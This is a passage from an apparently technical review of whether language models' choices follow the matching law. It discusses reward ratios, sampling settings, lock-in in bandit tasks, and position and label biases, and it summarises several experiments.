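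Studies of how models represent numbers internally suggest the same thing. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models compress larger numbers, much as people are thought to do on a mental number line. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the internal vectors that two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters produced for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. In both models, the distances between vectors followed differences in the numbers' logarithms much better than differences in the numbers themselves.

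A logarithmic representation does not guarantee a logarithmic choice rule, though. Cacioli also asked the models which of two quantities was larger, for example whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight". Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, which is within the human range. Mistral showed no such threshold, despite having the same kind of internal representation. Both models were at chance when they compared durations or distances, although they represented those logarithmically too. When Cacioli altered the models' representation of magnitude, their comparisons changed mainly if the alteration was in the early layers, where the logarithmic pattern was weakest.

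Buchanan and Foster's utility, by contrast, uses the return itself rather than its logarithm. It accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit differences on the pairs they had selected, and 48% to 71% on randomly drawn pairs. They did not report comparing it with a logarithmic utility, so the good fit does not rule one out. None of these experiments directly tests the choice between 20 coins and 10. The logarithm is a reasonable starting assumption, but an experimenter should run the ratio-or-difference test on the model in question before interpreting a fitted sensitivity.

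### Zero and negative rewards

A power function of a reward ratio also needs both rewards to be positive. If only option 2 pays nothing, the ratio is infinite, and if both options pay nothing, it is undefined. If one reward is positive and the other negative, the ratio is negative and has no logarithm. If both are negative, the ratio is positive, but the equation predicts the wrong preference. Suppose option 1 loses 25 coins and option 2 loses 75. The ratio is 1/3, so the equation predicts that an unbiased chooser with positive sensitivity will choose option 2 more often, although that option loses three times as much.

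Adding a constant to every reward removes the minus signs but makes the ratio depend on an arbitrary choice of constant. If we add 100 coins to each of those rewards, they become 75 and 25, with a ratio of 3. If we add 200, they become 175 and 125, with a ratio of 1.4. The difference rule avoids this problem because adding the same amount to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged.

Language models do not necessarily treat gains and losses alike, even when the options differ by the same amounts. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a bandit task with three options and ten turns. In one condition, the options' average rewards were 75, 50 and 25. In another, each average was 100 lower, at −25, −50 and −75. The other two conditions divided these rewards by 100. The prompt stated how often the model had chosen each option and that option's average reward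 so far.

The table gives the average number of options that OLMo 3.1 32B, one of the models, had tried by the tenth turn. In these runs, each option had a random string for a name (meaningful names had large effects of their own) and gave the same reward every time.

| Rewards of the three options | Described as a bandit task | Described as choosing a field to plant | Described as recommending clothes |
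|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 50, 25 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| −0.25, −0.50, −0.75 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| −25, −50, −75 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The first two rows have the same reward ratios, yet in the farming task OLMo tried nearly twice as many options when the rewards were small. The first and last rows have the same differences, yet OLMo tried many more options when the rewards were negative. Neither a ratio rule nor a difference rule alone explains both results. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a reward against the scale they would expect from their training text. A model may treat a first reward of 75 as good enough to stop searching, but try something else after a first reward of −25.

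This is only indirect evidence about sensitivity, because the number of options a model tries depends largely on what it predicts for the options it has not tried, and the matching law has no term for that prediction. Each figure in the table is also an average of only ten runs. Qwen3 32B tried nearly all three randomly named options on every scale, so the effect of scale does not hold for every model.

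In a second experiment, Austin and colleagues separated the effect of a reward's sign from that of its size. They forced the model's first choice, gave it a single reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether it switched on the next turn. OLMo and Qwen were much more likely to switch after a negative reward, and their chance of switching changed abruptly around zero. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed this effect only when clothing names suggested which option was best. The size of the reward had no clear effect, and the chance of switching sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the reward grew.

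For a matching fit, it would be sensible to keep all rewards positive and use numbers of similar size in every condition. The experimenter can then test losses in a separate regression that includes a loss term.

### When the formula fails

Even if logits follow the logarithm of reward, a = k/T holds only for ordinary softmax sampling of a single token. Greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, is the limit as the temperature approaches zero. Sensitivity is then infinite, but the model still switches options at the indifference ratio. The model in the worked example would always choose option 2 when r1/r2 was below 0.60 and always choose option 1 above it. An experimenter who saw it switch somewhere between 1:2 and 1:1 could find the switch point by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range.

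Truncated sampling causes a subtler problem by removing options the model would sometimes choose. Top-p sampling, a common version, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and drops the rest. If the threshold is 0.9 and option 1 has a probability of 0.92, the software drops option 2, so the model always chooses option 1 instead of choosing option 2 8% of the time. In the worked example, this would happen whenever option 1 paid more than about 9.4 times as much as option 2 at a temperature of 1, or more than 2.4 times as much at a temperature of 0.5. A line fitted across that cutoff would be too steep. Buchanan and Foster set the threshold to 1, which keeps every token, because truncation breaks the equivalence with a random utility model.

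More than one token may also stand for the same answer. Models often have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space before it, and Buchanan and Foster added up the probabilities of all the tokens that meant the same label. This is the right way to count choices, but it can make the indifference ratio depend on temperature. If option 1 had two equally likely tokens and option 2 only one, the odds of choosing option 1 would double at every temperature. In the worked example, the indifference ratio would then be 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 0.39 at 0.5. The effect is small if one token for each label has nearly all of that label's probability.

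In a bandit task, the model's logits also depend on the history in its context, which differs between runs. Suppose the history puts the log odds of option 1 at 3 in half the runs and at −1 in the other half. The model chooses option 1 95% of the time in the first group and 27% in the second, or 61% overall. Halving the temperature doubles the log odds to 6 and −2, and the overall share falls to 56%. Lowering the temperature has moved the pooled share closer to 50%, even though every choice follows the softmax formula. In a real run, temperature would also change the histories, since it affects which options the model tries.

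Reasoning before the answer causes a similar problem. The model's written reasoning usually determines its answer, so most of the randomness is in the reasoning rather than the answer token. Suppose the reasoning favours option 1 in 70% of samples and option 2 in the rest, and the model then gives the answer it argued for 99% of the time. It chooses option 1 in about 70% of samples. If we halve the temperature for the answer token alone, the share stays at about 70%, whereas applying the softmax formula to the overall odds would give 84%. Lowering the temperature for the reasoning as well might change the share a great deal, but we can't calculate by how much from the formula for a single token.

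Buchanan and Foster asked four of their open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The estimate of κ rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 in Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.249 to 0.260 in Gemma 2 9B. Risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two, so reasoning changed the measured preference as well as the consistency of the choices. A reasoning model's logits at the answer token describe only the last step of its decision, so to estimate its sensitivity and bias, the experimenter has to sample the whole response many times at each reward ratio and count the final answers. The estimates then apply to that model with those reasoning and sampling settings.

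## How strongly do tested language models follow reward?

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web found no published fit of the generalized matching law to a language model's choices. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) mentions the law but does not estimate a or b. The law appears there only as background to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers a small immediate reward to a larger later one but reverses that preference when both are far off.

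The closest evidence comes from experiments that gave models repeated choices, or changed a stated prize, and measured the response without fitting the matching law. In most of these experiments, the models responded strongly to reward. But some models responded mainly to the first few outcomes and others mainly to the last one, and a sensitivity fitted to their overall choice ratios would not show this difference.

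### Settling on one option

In their planet experiment, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 at four sampling settings. The table gives results for the strictest setting, with a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 0.5.

| Model | Equal odds: runs with at least 80% of visits to one planet | Equal odds: switches after an unrewarded visit | Odds of 0.75 against 0.25: visits to the better planet |
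|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% | 96% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 95% | 3% | 98% |

When the planets paid equally, almost every run showed lock-in, but different runs settled on different planets, so the averages look balanced. At a temperature of 1 and the same top-p threshold, DeepSeek divided its visits evenly overall, but the share each planet received had a standard deviation of 0.45 between runs. The maximum is 0.5, when every run sticks to one planet throughout. For people on a similar task, the standard deviation was 0.18.

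A standard deviation of 0.45 implies a correlation of about 0.81 between choices in the same run. After the earlier correction for dependent choices, each of DeepSeek's 100-trial runs provided little more information than one independent choice. Raising the temperature to 2 reduced the standard deviation only to 0.37.

We can still calculate a sensitivity if we pool the runs. In the strict setting, Gemini gave Planet X 61% of its visits at equal odds and 98% when X was three times as likely to give a reward. The line through those two points has a sensitivity of 3.1 and a bias of 1.6. A chooser with those parameters that made each choice independently would visit X about 61 times in every equal-odds run, give or take 5, but Gemini's counts were hardly ever in that range.

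The better planet was also always X, which the models nearly always visited first, and this can raise the sensitivity estimate. A chooser that starts with X, alternates until a planet gives a reward, and then stays with that planet permanently would settle on X in 57% of runs at equal odds and in 92% when X has the better odds, which gives a sensitivity of 2.0. If Y had the better odds, it would settle on Y in only 69% of runs. Including that third condition lowers the sensitivity to 1.5.

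Lock-in also appears when the options are other AI agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, Peer A, which answered correctly 60% of the time, and Peer B, which did so 50% of the time. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right, with a note that a peer with few attempts might deserve more testing. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each completed 30 runs of 50 questions. For all three, the distribution across runs of the number of questions sent to Peer A had two peaks, near 0 and near 50.

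Choi and colleagues then varied Peer A's accuracy from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, with Peer B still at 50%. This is the closest published design to a matching experiment, because it has nine programmed reward ratios, from 1:5 to 9:5. The choices remained polarised, even when the peers were equally accurate. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models. Qwen often sent nearly every question to Peer A, even when Peer A was right only 10% of the time.

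In a further test with accuracies of 60% and 40%, in half of its runs Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. If it chose one peer almost exclusively in nearly every run, the pooled choice ratio would be about 1 at a reward ratio of 1.5, so the pooled sensitivity would be about 0. That estimate would be very imprecise. If the test had 30 runs, like the main experiment, the 95% interval for the proportion of runs favoring the worse peer would be 31% to 69%, which corresponds to sensitivities from about −1.9 to 1.9.

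Lock-in could be avoided, though. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen the formula for a standard bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to the option with fewer trials, and the share of runs that ended on the worse peer fell to 23%. When an external calculator computed the scores, the share fell to 0%.

### The same ratio from two kinds of run

When runs settle on different options, pooling them can make it look as if each run mixed the options. Suppose option 1 in a bandit task gives a reward with probability 0.4 and option 2 with probability 0.1, and each of two models completes 100 runs of 100 choices. With the first model, 80 runs choose only option 1 and 20 choose only option 2. With the second, every choice in every run is random, with an 80% chance of option 1. Pooling the runs gives about 80% option 1 for both models.

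| | 80 runs locked on option 1, 20 on option 2 | Every run mixes 80:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total choices of options 1 and 2 | 8,000 and 2,000 | about 8,000 and 2,000 |
| Pooled choice ratio | 4 | about 4 |
| Average rewards per run | 34 | 34 |
| Typical rewards in a single run | 40 in 80 runs, 10 in the other 20 | 34 |
| Standard deviation of option 1's share between runs | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Chance that a choice repeats the previous one | 100% | 68% |
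| Standard error of the pooled share | 4 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |

The programmed reward ratio is also 4. If both models match in this way at other ratios, the pooled fit gives each a sensitivity of 1 and no bias. Their average reward is the same too.

With that sensitivity, doubling the reward ratio doubles the second model's odds of choosing option 1 on any trial. The first model settles on one option in each run, and the same sensitivity describes its chance of settling on option 1. Once a run has settled, further rewards have no effect, and no single run has a choice ratio of 4.

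An experimenter who finds lock-in could record only the option each run settled on and fit the equation to those results. The slope would then measure how strongly reward affects which option a run settles on. Reporting the percentage of runs that settled and how long they took to settle would also help, because the slope measures neither.

### What the learning models measured

Wang and colleagues explained their results with a model of trial-by-trial learning. It keeps an estimated value for each planet and, after each visit, moves the value of the visited planet a fraction A of the way towards the outcome. If A is 0.2 and the current value is 0.25, a reward coded as 1 raises the value to 0.40 and no reward lowers it to 0.20. The log odds of choosing X over Y are then

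τ × (value of X − value of Y)

where τ, called the inverse temperature, measures how sharply the choices follow the difference in value. It describes the fitted learning model, and is not simply 1 divided by the sampling temperature.

Wang and colleagues limited τ to values between 0 and 5. In the equal-odds condition, the group estimates were all between 4.998 and 5, with learning rates between 0.09 and 0.22. They concluded that the language models really were that deterministic and that the limit had not distorted the result. Later in the paper, they suggest more cautiously that fitting the learning model without the limit might show whether the learning model itself was wrong.

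A rough calculation indicates that the limit on τ did matter. The paper reports totals of about 25 rewards per 100 trials, so it probably coded a reward as 1 and no reward as 0. A planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time then has an average value of about 0.25. The difference in value between the planets is largest when the other planet's value is still 0. With τ at its maximum of 5, the log odds of staying are then 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, which is a 78% chance. The learning model therefore predicts that the language model will leave on at least 22% of trials, but in the strict setting DeepSeek and Gemini left after only 3% of unrewarded visits and almost never after a reward. τ would have to be about 14 to produce a 97% chance of staying.

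So the choices were more consistent than the learning model could reproduce, and the estimate of 5 mostly reflects the limit. The consistency also may not come from value. The values start at 0 and no outcome is negative, so the first planet to give a reward has a higher value than an untried one from then on. A chooser that only repeats its choices would look as if it were following value, and the learning model has no separate term for repetition.

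The same researchers raised the limit in a second experiment. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 runs of 250 trials in which the better planet changed. The two planets' chances of winning were 0.8 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.8. These chances changed once at least 7 of a model's last 10 choices matched a target, normally the better planet, or after 16 trials if they had not. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the better planet might change several times.

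The fitted inverse temperatures ranged from 3.3 to 8.5. Outcomes in this experiment were coded as 1 and −1, which doubles the gap between a win and a loss, so these values correspond to about 7 to 17 on a scale of 0 to 1. The converted values all exceed the earlier limit of 5, though the models and the task were different.

The estimates also depended on the rest of the learning model. When Wang and colleagues let each outcome change the unchosen planet's value in the opposite direction, DeepSeek's estimated inverse temperature fell from 7.5 to 2.5 in the condition where the next state was random. They warn that the parameter can also reflect other things that make choices consistent, including a tendency to repeat actions regardless of value.

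A high inverse temperature does not imply a high sensitivity. If a model's choice ratio hardly changes when the odds do, its sensitivity is near 0, however consistent its choices are. DeepSeek's inverse temperature was well above the human estimate of 1.3, but the model switched after only 4% of losses, compared with 50% for people and 21% to 24% for the other two models. After the better planet changed, DeepSeek stayed with the old one for an average of 20 to 27 trials. When the states changed in a fixed order, it won only 84 of 250 trials. Random choices would win about 125, because the two planets' chances of winning always add up to 1.

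Two other studies estimated consistency separately from a preference for one option, much as the matching law separates a from b. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports an average inverse temperature of 20.2 while models were learning and 11.3 when they later chose without feedback, along with a bias towards the first option listed. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that one OpenAI model and DeepSeek both chose very consistently in a gambling task with red and blue boxes. The OpenAI model had little or no colour preference, while DeepSeek had a strong one. These parameters belong to different equations, so they are not values of a and b.

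### Following the last outcome

Some models respond to reward on almost every trial but use very little of the history. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini-1.5 Flash with 110 people. Each made 100 choices between options A and B, and saw what both options had paid after every choice. The models received the history either as an ordinary chat or as a full list in every new prompt. The table shows how often people and models chose B in each of the four tasks. The model results are ranges across both models and both formats.

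| Option A pays | Option B pays | Average payoffs of A and B | Models choosing B | People choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1, or −10 one time in ten | 0 and −0.1 | 74–90% | 71% |
| Always 0 | −1, or 10 one time in ten | 0 and 0.1 | 14–49% | 28% |
| 6 half the time, otherwise 0 | 8 whenever A pays 6, otherwise 0 | 3 and 4 | 59–96% | 91% |
| 6 half the time, otherwise 0 | 9 whenever A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 3 and 4.5 | 50–61% | 65% |

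On average, the models and people seem fairly similar, and both usually chose the option with the lower average payoff in the first two tasks. But the sequence of choices was quite different. A rule that always picks whichever option paid more on the previous trial matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, but only 67% of people's. After a rare loss of 10, the models mostly avoided option B for one trial and then went back to choosing it as before.

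The fourth task shows that sensitivity can be near 0 even when reward determines a model's choices. In the chat format, both models followed the last-outcome rule on essentially every trial. A and B each gave the larger reward on half the trials, so the models chose B about half the time, although its average reward was 1.5 times A's. Their sensitivity to average reward would therefore be about 0.

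The same rule would produce strict matching if the experimenter varied how often each option was rewarded. Suppose B is the rewarded option on 80% of trials and A on the other 20%. A model that always chooses the option rewarded on the previous trial will pick B 80% of the time, so the choice ratio and the reward ratio are both 4. The two ratios would also be equal at any other split. This model has a sensitivity of 1 to the frequency of reward and 0 to its amount.

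These results look like the opposite of lock-in, in which models stayed with a planet after it gave no reward. This may be because Horowitz and Plonsky's models were also shown the other option's reward, so a bad outcome often came with evidence that the alternative was better. But the experiments also used different models and prompts, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Horowitz and Plonsky's two models were small and date from 2024, and newer models may use the history more.

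*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B preferred options that had done better than the alternatives they had been paired with, even when those options gave less reward in absolute terms. The preference disappeared when the models were prompted to estimate the expected outcomes before choosing.

The larger study that followed, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), tested four models on five bandit tasks in 1,200 runs. The models first learned about slot machines in fixed groups, mostly pairs, and were then tested on choices between machines from different groups. Some prompts listed the payoffs neutrally, while others stated how they compared. The explicit comparisons raised the share of correct choices within the original groups from 75% to 82%, but lowered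 it in the later test from 77% to 73%. In one task, a chooser that always maximised reward would pick the machine that had done better relative to its original partner on 62.5% of test trials. The models picked that machine on 72% of trials with the neutral prompt and 93% with the comparisons.

For a chooser of this kind, a sensitivity estimated on one pair of machines need not apply to another. Suppose a machine that pays 20 dollars on average was always paired with one that pays 30, and a machine that pays 18 was always paired with one that pays 12. A chooser that has learned only which machine in each pair paid more will prefer the 18-dollar machine to the 20-dollar one. Its sensitivity is positive within each original pair, but in the new pair it chooses the lower-paying machine more often, which would require a negative sensitivity if there were no bias.

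### Responding to a stated prize

The most recent evidence on how models respond to reward size comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which asked six models to play a version of matching pennies against an unnamed participant. One player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player gets k times a base prize for Top and Left, twice the base prize for Bottom and Right, and the base prize otherwise. Foster set k at 2, 4 and 8 and asked for each decision in a fresh conversation, so the models had no earlier outcomes to learn from.

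In equilibrium, the first player chooses Top half the time whatever the value of k, because the opponent responds to a larger prize for Top and Left by playing Left less often. But when the six models reasoned before answering, all of them chose Top more often as their own prize grew. At k = 8 they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% that Goeree and Holt found among people in the original 2001 experiment.

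Foster summarised the response with a straight line relating the probability of choosing Top to the natural logarithm of k, with slopes from 0.33 to 0.36. These slopes are not values of the sensitivity a, because the line's vertical axis is a probability rather than the logarithm of a choice ratio. They therefore do not show that the models undermatched severely.

A probability can't rise above 1, which limits the slope. At k = 2, where the two actions were equally attractive, the models chose Top about half the time when averaged over prompt versions, although most models nearly always took whichever action came first. If they chose Top every time at k = 8, the slope would be 0.5 / ln 4, or 0.36. The estimates lie between 0.33 and this maximum, so the models could hardly have responded more strongly.

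To calculate the sensitivity, a, we also need a reward ratio, and the game allows more than one. If the model's choices depend on the average prize for each action, with the opponent's Left and Right weighted equally, Top is worth (k + 1)/2 base prizes and Bottom is worth 1.5, so the ratio at k = 8 is 3. Without a bias, choosing Top 95% of the time then implies a sensitivity of 2.7, and 99.7% implies 5.3. If the model's choices depend on the largest prize for each action, the ratio is 4 and the same percentages imply sensitivities of 2.1 and 4.2. Foster's slope also hardly distinguishes between high sensitivities. With a reward ratio of 3 at k = 8, a sensitivity of 3 gives a slope of about 0.33 and a sensitivity of 10 gives one of 0.36.

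The experiment also includes a partial version of the ratio-or-difference test, because Foster used base prizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 dollars. A tenfold increase changed each model's average share by at most 4.4 percentage points. This is roughly what the matching law predicts, but shares already near 100% can't rise much further, so the result is weak evidence against a difference rule.

Access to a random number generator greatly changed how some models responded to the prize. The prompt offered each model up to four random numbers, which the model could ignore.

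| Model | Decisions in which it drew a number, k = 4 and 8 | Slope with the generator available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nearly all | 0.02 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (k = 8 only) | 0.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 0.35 |

Haiku's response fell from nearly the largest possible to almost none, although its weights and the prizes had not changed. Any sensitivity fitted to these choices would describe the model together with its tools.

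### Can a model mix its choices when told to?

Strict matching usually requires a chooser to split its choices between options, and Foster tested whether the models could do this on request. Foster prompted the model to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise, using nine probabilities between 1% and 99%. There was no opponent or prize, so the model did not have to work out the proportions itself.

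In separate conversations, reasoning models almost always chose the more likely letter. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma did so in every reply, Luna in all but 6 of 960, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. A model told to choose a letter two thirds of the time chose it almost every time. In a plot of the log choice ratio against the log of the stated odds, a model that followed the instruction exactly would have a slope of 1, but one that always chose the more likely letter has no finite slope.

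Foster also had the three open-weight models, Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron, answer without reasoning. Qwen's average error across the nine probabilities fell to 9.1 percentage points, from 18.4 with reasoning. But Gemma still chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 replies to prompts with unequal probabilities. Nemotron chose the letter named in the instruction 56% of the time even when the stated probability was 1%.

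The models could mix their choices in the right proportions when they had a random number generator. Haiku, Luna and Gemini chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 decisions, where exact mixing would give about 166. The three open-weight models were equally accurate. The failure without the generator therefore came from difficulty producing randomness rather than from misunderstanding the instruction.

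In a matching experiment, a fitted sensitivity may therefore not reflect how a model evaluates the options. A reasoning model's written reasoning might recommend strict matching, with 80% of choices going to option 1, but the model might then choose option 1 100% of the time because each conversation requires a single answer. Its sensitivity would have no finite estimate. If such a model's pooled choices are split 80:20, the experimenter should first check whether they differ between prompt versions or runs.

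Some models had another way to reach the stated proportions when they could see their earlier choices. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with its earlier choices in the prompt. When the stated probability was one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent random choices would produce exactly three in only about 12 of 48, so these two models appear to have adjusted their choices to reach a target count. The other four still chose the more likely letter nearly every time when the probabilities were unequal.

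A bandit task also shows the model its past choices, so a model could produce a ratio that looks like matching by choosing whichever option keeps its running totals near a target ratio. Its choice counts would then vary less between runs than if each choice were independent, so the usual standard errors would be too large, whereas with lock-in they are too small.

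## Would the bias parameter show a stable preference for an option?

Suppose a prompt offers two boxes, a wooden one called A and a metal one called B, and a language model opens the wooden box three times as often when both give the same reward. The fitted bias is then 3. The model might favour wood, but it might instead favour the letter A or whichever box the prompt lists first, in which case the bias would not reflect a preference between the boxes themselves.

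The possum experiment had a similar problem, and the researchers swapped the foods to separate the animals' taste for barley from their preference for the left lever. A language model requires two swaps, because an option's place in the list and its label can change independently.

### Position habits can average out

Foster's matching-pennies game shows how strong a model's habit of choosing by position can be. When the prize multiplier k is 2, the payoffs give a model no reason to prefer Top or Bottom. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, using three pairs of letters as labels. Within each pair, each letter stood for Top in half the versions, and Top came first in half.

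With reasoning on, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies at k = 2. Nemotron did so in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432, and the three closed models did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Each model still chose Top about half the time, because Top came first in half the prompts. A fit to the pooled choices would therefore give b = 1, as it would for a chooser with no bias.

If a model picks the first-listed option with probability f when both options give the same reward, it picks option 1 with probability f when that option is listed first and 1 − f when it is listed second. These two probabilities average one half, however strong the habit is.

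Pooling the two orders can also make a model look less sensitive to reward than it is. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 1, but coming first multiplies an option's odds of being chosen by 20. When option 1 yields four times as much reward as option 2, its odds are 80 to 1 if it comes first and 1 to 5 if it comes second. The model chooses it 98.8% of the time in one order and 16.7% in the other, or 57.7% overall. A line fitted to the pooled results at reward ratios of 1:4, 1:1 and 4:1 gives a sensitivity of only 0.22 and no bias.

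Gemma 4 behaved similarly when it answered without reasoning. At a base prize of 100 dollars and k = 4, it took the first-listed action in all 480 replies, although Top was worth 1.67 times as much as Bottom on average if the opponent was equally likely to play Left or Right. Because Top was listed first half the time, its pooled share was exactly one half, as if the larger prize had made no difference. At k = 8, where Top was worth three times as much as Bottom, its share rose to 92%.

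The position habit in those replies was too strong to give a finite estimate in log odds, but we can express it in reward. When Top came second, it had to be worth somewhere between 1.67 and 3 times as much as Bottom before Gemma 4 usually chose it. With reasoning on, 1.67 times was enough.

### Separating position, label and identity

Counterbalancing is still necessary, but the analysis has to keep track of which version of the prompt produced each choice. The logistic regression used earlier can do this if we split its intercept, ln b, into three parts:

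ln(B1/B2) = a ln(r1/r2) + i + pP + mL

Here P is 1 when option 1 comes first and −1 when it comes second, and L is 1 when option 1 has the label A and −1 when it has the label B. The coefficient p measures the position habit, and m measures the label preference. The identity term, i, is any preference for option 1 that doesn't depend on its position or label. All three are in log odds, and temperature divides each by the same amount.

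Estimating the three terms separately requires a crossed design, which combines both positions with both labels at every reward ratio. The table shows the four versions for an invented model with i = 0.4, p = 1 and m = 0.2.

| Place of option 1 | Label of option 1 | Log odds at equal pay | Choices of option 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | i + p + m = 1.6 | 83 |
| First | B | i + p − m = 1.2 | 77 |
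| Second | A | i − p + m = −0.4 | 40 |
| Second | B | i − p − m = −0.8 | 31 |

The four log odds average 0.4, which is i, so the model's preference for option 1 itself is e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1. Averaging the four percentages instead would give 58%, which corresponds to a bias of only 1.37. The log odds average 1.4 when option 1 comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, and half the difference is p. The same calculation for the two labels gives m.

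If A always comes first, only the top and bottom rows of the table occur. We can still recover i, but only the sum of the other two terms. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment has this limitation, because they swapped the portfolios between A and B but always listed A first. They did try randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference.

Labels affected some of the immediate answers in Foster's data. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its letter was Z than when it was W, but chose the first-listed action almost exactly half the time. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when its letter was J than when it was F. With reasoning on, the letters hardly mattered. All six models chose each letter between 47% and 53% of the time, but chose the first-listed action between 61% and 82% of the time. An experimenter should therefore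 use several pairs of labels and estimate m separately for each pair.

If the options, such as two boxes, differ only in their labels, i should be zero. A clearly non-zero estimate would mean that the experimenter had failed to control something.

Sometimes an option's name can't be separated from the option. Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (2026) asked 42 models to choose between pairs of ordinary words, in both orders. The models picked "sweet" over "bitter" 91% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview showed almost no preference for either position but strong preferences for particular words, while GPT-5.4 chose the second word 65% of the time. Swapping the order separates a preference for a position from a preference for a word, but it doesn't show whether a model favours the word "sweet" or sweetness itself. To test this, the experimenter could give the options neutral labels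 and describe each in several ways.

### Does position matter only when the options are close?

Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of portfolios to seven open-weight models in both arrangements. If a model favoured the same position both times, its position habit had determined the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had about equal utility, as estimated for that model.

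A constant position habit would look much like one that disappears when one option is clearly better. The table shows the effect of a position habit of p = 1 as the difference between the options grows.

| Log odds due to the options themselves | Choices of the better option when it comes first | When it comes second | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equally good) | 73% | 27% | 46 |
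| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 |
| 4 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6 |

The habit has the same strength in every row, but its effect on the percentages nearly vanishes because they have little room to change. We have to compare log odds to find out whether a habit weakens. For a pair of portfolios, half the sum of the log odds of A in the two arrangements gives the position habit, and half the difference gives the effect of the portfolios.

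On this scale, the habit was fairly constant in some models but not in others. Buchanan and Foster divided the pairs into thirds by how difficult the choice should be. The average habit differed by no more than about 0.1 between thirds for the two Llama models, but by about 0.9 for Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. Qwen3 8B leaned towards the first option by 0.30 on the pairs selected for the main analysis, but towards the second by about 0.99 on pairs drawn at random.

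The habit could also be much stronger when the options were identical. For Qwen3 14B, the estimate was 1.4 when the portfolios differed, which multiplies the odds of the first option by about 4. When both options were the same portfolio, the model's average score implies a habit of at least 7.7, or odds of roughly 2,000 to 1. In a matching experiment, b is supposed to be the choice ratio at equal rewards, but a value measured only there could greatly exaggerate the bias at every other reward ratio.

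A position habit that is small in log odds may still be equivalent to a large difference in expected return. In Buchanan and Foster's model, κ converts utility into logits, so dividing the habit by κ expresses it in percentage points of expected return. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest habit of the seven models in log odds, at 0.17, but the largest by this measure. For Llama, being listed first had the same effect on an option as about 4.5 extra points of return. For Gemma 4, being listed second had the same effect as 0.4 extra points.

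Reasoning strengthened the habit in three of the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested with it, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, a lean of 0.30 towards the first option became a lean of 1.14 towards the second. More consistent choices do not fully explain the increase in Llama, because the value of coming first also rose, from 4.5 to about 14 points of return. All four models were much smaller than the Gemma 4 that reasoning helped in Foster's game.

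### Adding an option nobody should choose

Adding a third option may change the bias between the first two, as Buchanan and Foster found when they added an inferior portfolio. For Qwen3 14B and Gemma 2, the average score is what we would get if the odds changed by a factor of about 5 every time. A change of that size could raise a bias of 1.5 to 7.5 or lower it to 0.3, and the score does not show the direction.

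They had already corrected these results for position, so the position habit alone doesn't explain the shift. They report that models with stronger position habits tended to shift more, but the correlation between the two scores across their twelve models is only about 0.24, and Gemma 2 shifted a lot despite choosing fairly evenly among identical portfolios. The identity term in the regression therefore describes a preference within one particular menu.

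### How much difference can a name make?

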